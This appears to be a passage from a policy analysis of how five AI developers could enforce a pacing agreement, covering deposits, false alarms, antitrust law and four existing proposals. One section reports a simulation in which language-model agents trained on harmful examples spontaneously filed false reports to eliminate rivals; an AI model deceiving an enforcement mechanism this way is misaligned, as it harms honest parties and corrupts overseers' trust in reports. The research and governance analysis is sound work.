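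Players became more patient when errors were possible. With a benefit of 8 points, 66% continued to cooperate after the other player's first defection, compared with 42% when there were no errors. Players who had begun to punish returned to cooperation 32% of the time, compared with 19% without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that halving the error rate to one in 16 made players even more patient, with 77% continuing to cooperate after a first defection and punishers returning to cooperation 47% of the time.

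They then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how many points each strategy would earn against that mix of opponents:

| Strategy | Benefit twice the cost | Benefit four times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 8.53 | 21.04 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 8.40 | 23.99 |
| Stop for good after two rounds in a row with a defection | 9.03 | 27.90 |
| Copy the other player's last move | 8.71 | 29.01 |
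| Defect only after two defections in a row | 8.69 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | 6.92 | 28.13 |

Where cooperation is very valuable, a player that forgives does much better than one that never forgives. Where the benefit is only twice the cost, a player does better by waiting for a second defection before retaliating, but not by forgiving afterwards. The five-developer example is closer to this case, since complying costs a developer 6 units and spares its rivals 12. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, always defecting earned the most. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records one successful repeat of the experiment.

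Lenient rules can be exploited. If an opponent punishes only two defections in a row, a player can defect every second round without being punished. At the highest benefit, a strategy of defecting once and then playing leniently would have earned 29.73 points, slightly more than any strategy people commonly used. Such exploitation is harmless in a game of about eight rounds, but a developer might need only one unpunished training run.

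The players also had much better evidence than the developers would. When a player defected twice, both moves showed up as defections 77% of the time, so waiting for a second defection still caught most persistent cheats. At the developers' 30% detection rate, waiting for two alarms in a row would catch only 9% of breaches that last two quarters. Developers can treat a company leniently after a first alarm, but they still need to investigate it.

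### When the accuser is a competitor

A rival may also raise the alarm. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups of language-model agents that competed to market products, win chatbot users or catch fish from a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were "bad". Some had been trained on examples of harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others had been told to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules.

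Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removed the accused agent from the game. Agents trained on the harmful examples filed false reports to eliminate competitors, although nobody had trained them to do so. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because overfishing hurt the agents that reported it. AI developers compete for customers and share the risk of an accident, so they have reasons to file both false and accurate reports.

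Ye and Steinhardt tested four improvements. The scores below are for agents trained on the harmful examples. A score of 1 means that the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random:

| What follows a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal of the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A check before removal | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| A check, with removal of the accuser if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
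| A check only if the accusers are reliable enough | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with escalating penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Checking a report before acting on it helped in nearly every setting, but in one with explicit instructions to abuse the reports, it changed the fishing score by no more than a rounding difference. Removing the accuser after a failed report deterred false accusations but also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. In the chatbot simulation, this rule did worse than chance.

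The most dependable mechanism, which came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, gave each agent a reliability score that determined how much its reports counted. The score began at 2/3, and each false report counted more heavily against it than the last. An agent with five accurate and five false reports would have a score of 0.54 if both kinds counted equally. If the first false report counted three times as much as an accurate one, the second six times and so on, the score would be 0.13, and other agents would have to support its next accusation before anyone checked it. The escalation applied only to false accusations, and agents that broke the other rules faced removal each time.

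A simulation like this can reveal a loophole and compare several rules under the same conditions, but it cannot show how often companies would use the loophole. Companies have lawyers and shareholders, their reputations last longer than 15 rounds, and a false accusation could bring a lawsuit. Ye and Steinhardt also chose the share of bad agents, and another language model decided which agents had really broken the rules. The result supports checking rivals' accusations and remembering who made false ones, but it does not show how severely to penalise a developer.

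### What should happen after an alarm

An earlier example assumed that an investigation clears 80% of innocent suspects and confirms 80% of guilty ones. If the developers require several independent investigations to agree before they take a deposit, the deposit has to be larger, because more guilty companies escape. But false alarms become much less expensive:

| Investigations that must confirm the alarm | Chance that the accused is guilty | Deposit needed | Lifetime cost of false alarms to each developer |
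|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| One | 20% | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| Two | 49% | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Three | 80% | 43.5 | 0.2 |

These figures are for monitoring without embedded evaluators, where each company is in breach in one of every 100 quarters. The second investigation saves each developer 2 units and the third saves less than half a unit, so two may be enough to justify taking a deposit. The developers could still require a third before publicly declaring that a company broke its word.

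Each investigation also uses up time. If a secret run needs two quarters to produce a lasting lead and the alarm sounds after one, the developers have 13 weeks left. A rule could divide them roughly like this:

1. Within three days, a team that did not raise the alarm checks for simple errors, such as a mislabelled computing job.
2. The accused developer sees the evidence and has two weeks to answer. It can show its records to evaluators who must keep them secret from its rivals. If it refuses, the investigators may count the refusal against it.
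3. Two separate teams investigate and report by the end of the sixth week. The enforcement body then decides whether to take the deposit.
4. The developer can appeal to people who took no part in the decision, but any restriction on the suspected run stays in place until they rule.

The developers may need to restrict the run long before the sixth week. After a single alarm, the accused is 16.5 times as likely to be innocent as guilty. If pausing the run costs an innocent developer 1 unit, an immediate pause is worthwhile when waiting would let a guilty developer do more than 16.5 units of harm. An ordinary breach costs the four rivals 12 units a quarter, so the developers could wait for the first checks. But suppose the delay also gave A a 10% chance of winning outright, in which case each rival would lose 90 units of future earnings. The expected harm would rise by 36 units to 48, and the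 developers should pause the run the same day.

The agreement has to authorise such a pause in advance, because negotiating one after the alarm could take longer than the response window. The pause should expire unless the investigators renew it, and the fund should compensate the developer if they clear it. Otherwise a rival could slow A down with repeated accusations without losing anything itself.

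A developer that breaches the agreement needs a way to regain good standing, because a permanently excluded developer has no reason to restrain itself. It could regain that standing by locking away the forbidden model, replacing its deposit and accepting closer inspection for a year. Because it cannot give back the capability it gained, it might also have to wait until its rivals had caught up before training anything larger. Minor offences should drop off a developer's record after a few clean quarters. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per quarter, even a developer that always complies will set off an alarm about once every five years, so a permanent record would eventually make every developer look like a repeat offender.

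## Getting developers to join and staying within competition law

A developer can avoid every penalty in the agreement by never signing it, so the rules must also make joining worth more than staying out. Competition law makes this harder, because an agreement among rivals to slow down may be illegal, and so may some ways of pressuring a developer that refuses to sign.

### How a larger penalty discourages joining

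Suppose each developer has its own monitor, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 30% detection rate, and an outside fund keeps any deposit that a developer forfeits. At a discount factor of 0.9, a deposit of L units has to satisfy two conditions:

- Complying beats breaching if 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.05) × L ≥ 6.
- Joining beats staying out if 100 − 0.45L is at least what the developer would earn outside.

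A larger deposit makes the first condition easier to meet but makes the second harder because of false alarms. The first condition still requires a deposit of at least 26.7 units. If A's refusal to sign would send everyone back to racing, A would earn 40 units by refusing, so it would join with any deposit up to about 133 units. The earlier ceiling of 41.4 is lower because it applies to a developer that has just lost one deposit and has to pay another.

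With a deposit of 35 units, complying beats breaching by 1.9 units and joining beats a race by 44. The table shows what happens to these margins when one number at a time falls or rises by half:

| What changes | Margin for complying: down by half | Up by half | Margin for joining: down by half | Up by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the deposit** | −2.1 | 5.8 | 52 | 36 |
| **Detection probability** | −2.9 | 6.6 | 44 | 44 |
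| **False-alarm rate** | 2.7 | 1.1 | 52 | 36 |
| **Gain from a breach** | 4.9 | −1.1 | 44 | 44 |
| **Advantage of the agreement over a race** | 1.9 | 1.9 | 14 | 74 |

Better detection deters breaches without making membership less attractive, and fewer false alarms both strengthen deterrence and make membership more attractive. A designer should therefore improve the monitoring before raising the deposit. The numbers are only illustrative, and in practice detection and false alarms may not change independently, since a more sensitive monitor usually raises more false alarms.

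Joining is much better for A than refusing only if its refusal restarts the race. If the other four go ahead without A, A earns 16 units every quarter, or 160 in total, and would refuse to join however small the deposit.

### Why large coalitions may achieve little

Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem for countries affected by shared pollution. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The members cut pollution by the amount that is best for them as a group, and the only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members cut less. In one version of the model, a coalition holds with no more than three members, however many countries there are. In another, a large coalition can hold, but only if full cooperation would make the countries little better off than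 no cooperation.

A simplified version with the five developers shows why. It assumes that members restrain themselves only if this makes them better off as a group, and it leaves out the cost of enforcement. Four members earn 7 units each by holding back, compared with 4 in a race. Three members earn 4 each either way, and the example assumes that they would race. A coalition of four therefore holds, because a member that left would restart the race and earn 4 instead of 7. A coalition of five does not hold, because the other four would keep holding back if one member left, and that member would earn 16 instead of 10.

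The result changes with the harm that each racing developer does to each of the others, which is 3 units in the main example:

| Harm to each rival | Group's gain if all five hold back | Size of the coalition that holds | Group's gain from that coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | 110 | 2 | 44 |

When the harm is small, developers gain from restraint only if all five take part. No member wants to leave, because leaving would end the coalition. When the harm is large, even two developers gain by holding back together, so the other three can stay out, knowing that those two will continue.

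Barrett's model assumes that countries are identical and cannot threaten a deserter with anything that would hurt themselves. Real developers may have other ways to deter members from leaving. Still, his result is a reason to be cautious when every leading developer signs readily, because the agreement may require little that they would not have done anyway.

### Minimum numbers and benefits for members

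Many treaties take effect only after enough parties have joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

A similar clause could require all five developers to sign. Developer A would then choose between an agreement worth 88 units, after subtracting losses from false alarms, and a race worth 40. But A might refuse anyway and expect the others to drop the clause, since going ahead without A would be worth 58 units to each of them. A minimum of four signatories is more credible, because three members would do worse together than in a race. However, each of the five would like to be the one that stays out, so each may delay signing, hoping the others sign first.

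*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club whose members commit to a minimum carbon price and make it expensive to stay out by putting a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 world regions, the only coalitions that are stable without a penalty on outsiders cut emissions very little, but modest tariffs can support a large coalition that makes deep cuts. Members also gain from modest tariffs, so they have less reason to leave the punishment to others. Nordhaus would change international trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but that change would itself require wide agreement.

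For the five developers, joining has to become 7.2 units a quarter more attractive relative to staying out, because A gives up 6 units by complying and loses another 1.2 to false alarms. The agreement can make up the difference by charging outsiders, giving members benefits, or both. Suppose each member gains 2.5 units a quarter for every other member, perhaps from shared computing power or cheaper insurance. A would then gain only 5 units with two other members but 7.5 with three, enough to make joining worthwhile. A minimum-participation clause is particularly useful here because it lets a developer sign early without the risk of belonging to a group too small to make up for its losses.

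Withholding safety research or threat warnings from developers that don't join could backfire, just as it could with an offender. Chips and cloud computing give much more leverage because every developer needs them and few companies supply them. But suppliers lose sales when they refuse a customer, so their governments would probably have to apply the pressure.

American policy in late 2026 shows how unsteady that pressure can be. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. In November it issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through data centres in other countries. Congress was also considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote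 access to them. Such a ban might slow Chinese developers, but it would give them no reason to join an agreement, because they would lose the chips either way. A restriction can work as Nordhaus's tariff does only if it ends when a developer signs and submits to inspection.

### Developers outside the agreement

Some developers will stay out whatever the terms. A foreign laboratory may answer to a government that wants it to catch up. An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run the model and train it further. Nobody can recall the model after that, and inspecting the developer does not reveal what others do with it. New companies may also enter the market after the first members sign, attracted by the customers that members give up by slowing down.

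The agreement does not need to include every developer. If danger depends mainly on the most advanced developer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer far behind adds little risk. Membership matters for any developer that could pass the agreed limit before the others had time to respond. A designer can therefore set an entry threshold based on computing power or capability, and offer every developer that reaches it the same terms as the founders.

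An outsider close to the frontier is a more serious problem. Suppose a sixth developer, F, races while the original five hold back. F reduces each member's payoff by 3 units a quarter, but it would do so even if they were racing, so its presence alone is no reason to abandon the agreement. But if F also has a 10% chance each quarter of winning outright, the members' discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81, which reduces the agreement's advantage over a race from 60 units to about 32. If racing would reduce F's chance of winning, the members may prefer to race.

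The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition of states can hold together without every state joining if it controls advanced chips. The team is part of a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction, and it proposes a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. Members would move their chips into monitored data centres and deny outsiders both new chips and the machines that make them. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

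Members would get supervised access to computing power, and poorer countries would also get technical help. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services. Anyone approaching superintelligence, whether inside or outside the treaty, would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of hardware. A state that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help dismantle its most dangerous capacity, so that it could not join, accumulate chips and then leave with them.

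The MIRI team acknowledges that with partial membership, researchers may move to countries outside the treaty, and members have to pay to monitor every outsider. The monitoring burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share it. In Gan's model, a pause fails if monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. The team expects the United States and China to join early and carry most of the expense. The argument is plausible if both join, because no other country could easily replace the chip supply chain, but it assumes agreement between the two states that are hardest to bring together.

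The strongest objection is that dangerous training may need less computing power over time, which would let more groups break the rules. Suppose a dangerous run needs 100,000 leading chips today and the requirement halves every year. After four years it would need 6,250 chips, too few for satellites to reliably find at a single site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 3.36 million leading chips belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Those chips could support at most 33 such runs at once today, and at most 537 after four years. Even if a fifth of the chips wore out each year, the number of possible runs would grow by 60% a year.

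Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become unmanageable before other parts of enforcement do. Inspectors can still follow new chips from the factory and monitor those in known data centres, because they track each chip individually. A coalition that starts early would therefore have fewer hidden chips to find later. The MIRI team also proposes banning research that would make dangerous training cheaper, and forbidding citizens of member states from helping with it anywhere. Governments would then have to monitor people as well as hardware, which is more intrusive and probably less reliable.

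### When a pause counts as a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

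Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. To test this, a company would have to risk years of litigation.

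The risk of litigation also affects the decision to join. The agreement is worth 48 units more to A than a race. If membership carried a 20% chance of a lawsuit that would cost A 300 units, the expected loss would be 60, and A would refuse to sign even if its refusal restarted the race. Successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If they could collect only the losses themselves, the same lawsuit would cost A 100 units and the expected loss would be 20, so A would join.

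Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties all make a pause more effective, but also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

Joint refusals to deal also carry antitrust risk. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of clothing makers that refused to supply shops selling copies of their designs. The Guild inspected shops, held hearings and fined members that broke its rules, much as a pacing agreement might, and the Court counted this private enforcement against it. In 1985, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the Court was more lenient towards a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. The leading AI developers would find it difficult to rely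 on that reasoning if they jointly cut a rival off from chips or cloud computing. Government restrictions, such as export controls, avoid this problem.

### How exposure varies with the kind of pause

The legal risk depends on who makes the decision to pause and what the developers promise one another:

| Kind of pause | Exposure under US antitrust law | Use for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: a developer decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | None, since rivals can continue |
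| Conditional: a developer offers to pause if its rivals do | Uncertain, because the offer may count as an invitation to collude | Builds confidence but sets no penalty |
| Auditor-based: each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate, because one developer's failed test can still stop another's work | Allows monitoring and penalties under contract |
| Formal agreement among developers | High, with a risk of per se illegality | Allows every kind of penalty |
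| Legally required | Very low for whatever the law requires | Strong, but only within the law's reach |

A conditional offer to rivals may carry more legal risk than it appears to. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which the company would stop competing so hard on price with its only rival. The FTC could act without the rival accepting. Anthropic has said publicly that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its motive is very different from Valassis's, but a lawyer would still want to know how a court would interpret the offer.

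Felstead considers the auditor-based version more defensible than a formal agreement. In the fullest proposal of this kind, by Alaga and Schuett, when one developer gets a dangerous test result, the others pause similar work. An auditor that only inspected each company and published its findings would be legally safer. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that embedded evaluators do not require competitors to coordinate. It also says a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much more favourably than a promise to slow development collectively.

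### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. The Act could cover a shared safety laboratory, but it generally does not protect promises to limit a member's other research, and a pause consists mainly of such promises.

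A 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department gives companies some assurance that they can exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using it as a template for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but says the statement probably doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or their release dates. An alarm about a forbidden run falls between sharing technical information and coordinating development, which is another reason for inspectors to report only whether a developer has complied.

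Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, although a court may find it persuasive. Stanley Woodward, the head of the department's antitrust division, has said that any leading AI laboratory with a concern would get a meeting.

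Informal White House support offers less protection. The signatories of its Accord have agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But in 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that government officials knew about it and tacitly approved.

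### Requests for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had already tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt by the largest companies to keep competitors out. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies share this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

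No exemption appears to have followed by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether developers needed one. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that agencies could correct bad guidance more easily than Congress could correct a bad law. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Felstead wants the agencies to explain in the new version when a court could judge a pause under the rule of reason.

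The critics' suspicion is reasonable, since a pacing agreement would raise its members' profits if it also kept competitors out. A designer can reduce this risk by admitting any developer that meets a published standard, barring discussion of prices and customers, and giving the agreement an expiry date. Open admission also brings in new entrants, so it helps meet the participation condition as well as competition law.

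### Pauses required by law

A legal duty to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Developers can also lobby for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. The bills before Congress would cover very different amounts of a pacing agreement:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
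- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.
- Anthropic's draft bill would let only a federal judge halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

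An emergency order against A's model would protect A when it stopped, but it would not protect B, C, D and E if they had privately agreed to stop too. A general rule, such as the waiting period Amodei wants before developers use new models in research, would cover all five. It would still not apply to developers outside the country's jurisdiction.

European Union law could also apply. It expressly prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, with exceptions only under strict conditions, including that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes an EU regulation on joint research that treats cooperation as likely to promote progress if the partners contribute complementary skills. That reasoning applies better to shared safety research than to a pause.

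Separate contracts with an auditor may also give less protection in Europe. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), discussing pricing software, explains that European enforcers need not prove a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or exchange of information can be enough. An exemption from Congress would not change this, since EU competition law can apply to foreign companies whose agreements affect European markets.

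## Checking a draft rule against existing proposals

A reader can check any draft rule by asking eight questions:

1. What counts as a breach, and could an inspector confirm it or rule it out?
2. What signal reveals a breach, and does it arrive within the response window?
3. Who loses something when a breach comes to light, and is the loss larger than the gain?
4. Who pays for the punishment, and do they pay before or after the breach?
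5. When the time comes, will the punishers be better off punishing than forgiving?
6. How can a wrongly accused developer clear itself?
7. Why would a developer join, and why would it stay?
8. When do the parties revise the rule, and who decides?

One missing answer can make a rule fail even if the others are sound. A large deposit deters nobody if no signal reveals a breach, and a reliable signal achieves little if nobody will act on it. The four proposals below have different purposes, so a gap in one isn't always a mistake, but anyone turning that proposal into a pacing agreement would have to fill it.

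### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that all leading developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each leading model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
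3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who makes developers comply:

- Voluntary pausing relies on public pressure and whistleblowers.
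- In a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract, monitor one another and pay penalties for breaking it. An independent arbitrator settles disputes.
- With a mutual auditor, every developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests, tells the others about a failure and decides when work can resume.
- Under a legal requirement, a regulator alerts the other developers, decides when they can resume and can fine those that don't comply.

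Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it would do more than public pressure and developers might still accept it. They deliberately leave open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and regard the right threshold as an unsolved problem. A pause is so intrusive that it should be rare, but a threshold set too high would let dangerous models through. They also don't define which models count as similar.

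A coordinated pause affects every developer, but it isn't a collective sanction, because failing a test is not a breach. It also reduces the disadvantage of being honest, because a developer that reports a dangerous result doesn't have to stop alone while its rivals continue. However, a developer that has fallen behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett consider this a danger when developers use different auditors.

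### The White House Accord

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the six companies that signed the Accord promised. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

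The meeting on 3 December added deadlines, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance.

The Accord has no limit on the pace of development, no common auditor, no shared testing method and no penalty. The closest thing to an explanation in its text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

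Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that the measures might later become law. In a post that thezvi quotes, Altman suggested that discussing perplexity could contribute to those standards. The Accord could therefore become a pacing agreement, but the companies have not yet promised one.

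### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's principles are an outline for American legislation, so a government agency would enforce them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, summarises them in detail:

1. A company assesses the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the model. The government can block its training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
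3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do at banks. They come from the government or from private organisations that it licenses.
4. A company waits, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The agency can lengthen the wait, and some safety and security work would probably be exempt.
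5. The agency sets capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements. It blocks any model that passes a threshold without meeting them, even if the model poses no imminent danger.

Amodei leaves out a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and because he believes AI has great benefits and developers can build it safely. He prefers a law to enforcement by the companies because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi). He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the new law.

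Anthropic's voluntary measures are milder than the proposed law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period wholly inadequate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may extend it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

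### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft treaty. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover the kind of training run that produced some existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

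Scher and colleagues dislike the treaty's ban on research that would make training cheaper, but they think the treaty would fail without it, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year.

Inspections, interviews with researchers and intelligence work could reveal a secret breach, but they can't stop a state that breaks the treaty openly. In that case, members would try diplomacy before escalating from sanctions to destroying hardware.

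The draft leaves existing chips in service, although a state that broke away could then resume training quickly. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might delay such a state by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of today's AI. Restricting the use of existing models would require more invasive controls, so they don't do it. They leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate. One possible condition is that researchers have spent many years successfully solving alignment problems, which concern making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

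### How the four proposals compare

The table uses the mutual-auditor version of coordinated pausing.

| Question | Coordinated pausing | White House Accord | Amodei's principles | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is a breach?** | Avoiding the tests, or working through a pause | Lacking one of the four layers | Skipping an assessment or the wait, or lacking required safeguards | Training above the limits, or doing banned research |
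| **What reveals it?** | The auditor's access to models | Internal teams and hired auditors | Embedded evaluators and government tests | Chip inspections, interviews and intelligence |
| **Who is penalised?** | The developer that breaks its contract | Nobody | The developer whose model the agency blocks | The state or group that breaks the rules |
| **Who pays to punish?** | Not settled | Nobody has to | The government | Member states |
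| **Is punishing credible?** | Doubtful | There is no penalty to carry out | Yes, within one country | Against small states, but less so against large ones |
| **How are errors corrected?** | The auditor investigates during the pause | The board committee oversees repairs | An administrative process governs blocking | Each power can check the evidence itself |
| **Why join?** | Rivals stop too | Public trust and good relations with the government | The law requires it | Fear of superintelligence, benefits for members and pressure on outsiders |
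| **When is it revised?** | When the auditor updates its tests | When the companies agree on new standards | When the agency changes the thresholds or the wait | When members change the limits or end the halt |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The Accord has no formal penalty, but a company that ignored it might lose customers or the administration's goodwill. A listed company that falsely told investors it had hired an auditor could also face legal action. All of these consequences depend on outsiders finding out, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

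The credibility of coordinated pausing depends on the contract. Alaga and Schuett point out that in many countries it is difficult or impossible to force a party to keep its promise, so a developer could pay the penalty and keep working. The penalty therefore deters a developer only if it exceeds what the developer expects to gain from breaking the contract. Holding a deposit would at least ensure that the developer paid.

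The penalty under Amodei's principles may be too small. If an agency only blocks the forbidden model, a developer that is caught loses only what it spent on training, and one that goes unnoticed keeps the model. A breach may therefore still be worth trying unless the law adds a fine. The quality of the assessments is also uncertain. thezvi expects that a company could meet the reporting requirement without revealing much, and Hot Air claims that the outside evaluators are too close to Anthropic to be independent. Hot Air supports this partly with gossip, but a law would still have to specify who can license an evaluator and which financial ties disqualify one.

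The MIRI draft is most doubtful when the offender is one of the two leading members. If China openly broke the treaty, the United States would have to tolerate the project, attack the data centres of a nuclear power or resume its own development. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to decide whether someone else's secret project is more dangerous than abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Enforcement between the two countries may therefore depend on the threat to resume development, which is hard to believe from a government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone.

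### A draft rule for the five developers

None of the four proposals combines a penalty larger than the gain from a breach with punishers who have already paid for it. A rule for developers A to E could do so as follows:

1. A member commits a breach if it starts a training run above the agreed compute limit without declaring it, gives a false account of how it uses its chips, or refuses its evaluators access.
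2. Independent evaluators work inside every company. They report any suspicion to an enforcement body immediately, and tell the other members only whether the company has complied.
3. An alarm temporarily stops the suspected run. Two separate teams investigate, the accused developer answers the evidence, and the enforcement body decides within six weeks. If it clears the developer, it pays compensation for the delay.
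4. Each member keeps 25 units on deposit with an outside fund. If both teams confirm a breach, the member loses the deposit, locks away the model and has to pay a new deposit to remain a member. The fund returns its income to the members in fixed, equal rebates.
5. Members pay for the evaluators and the enforcement body in advance. Missing a payment is a breach, and members have no power to waive a penalty.
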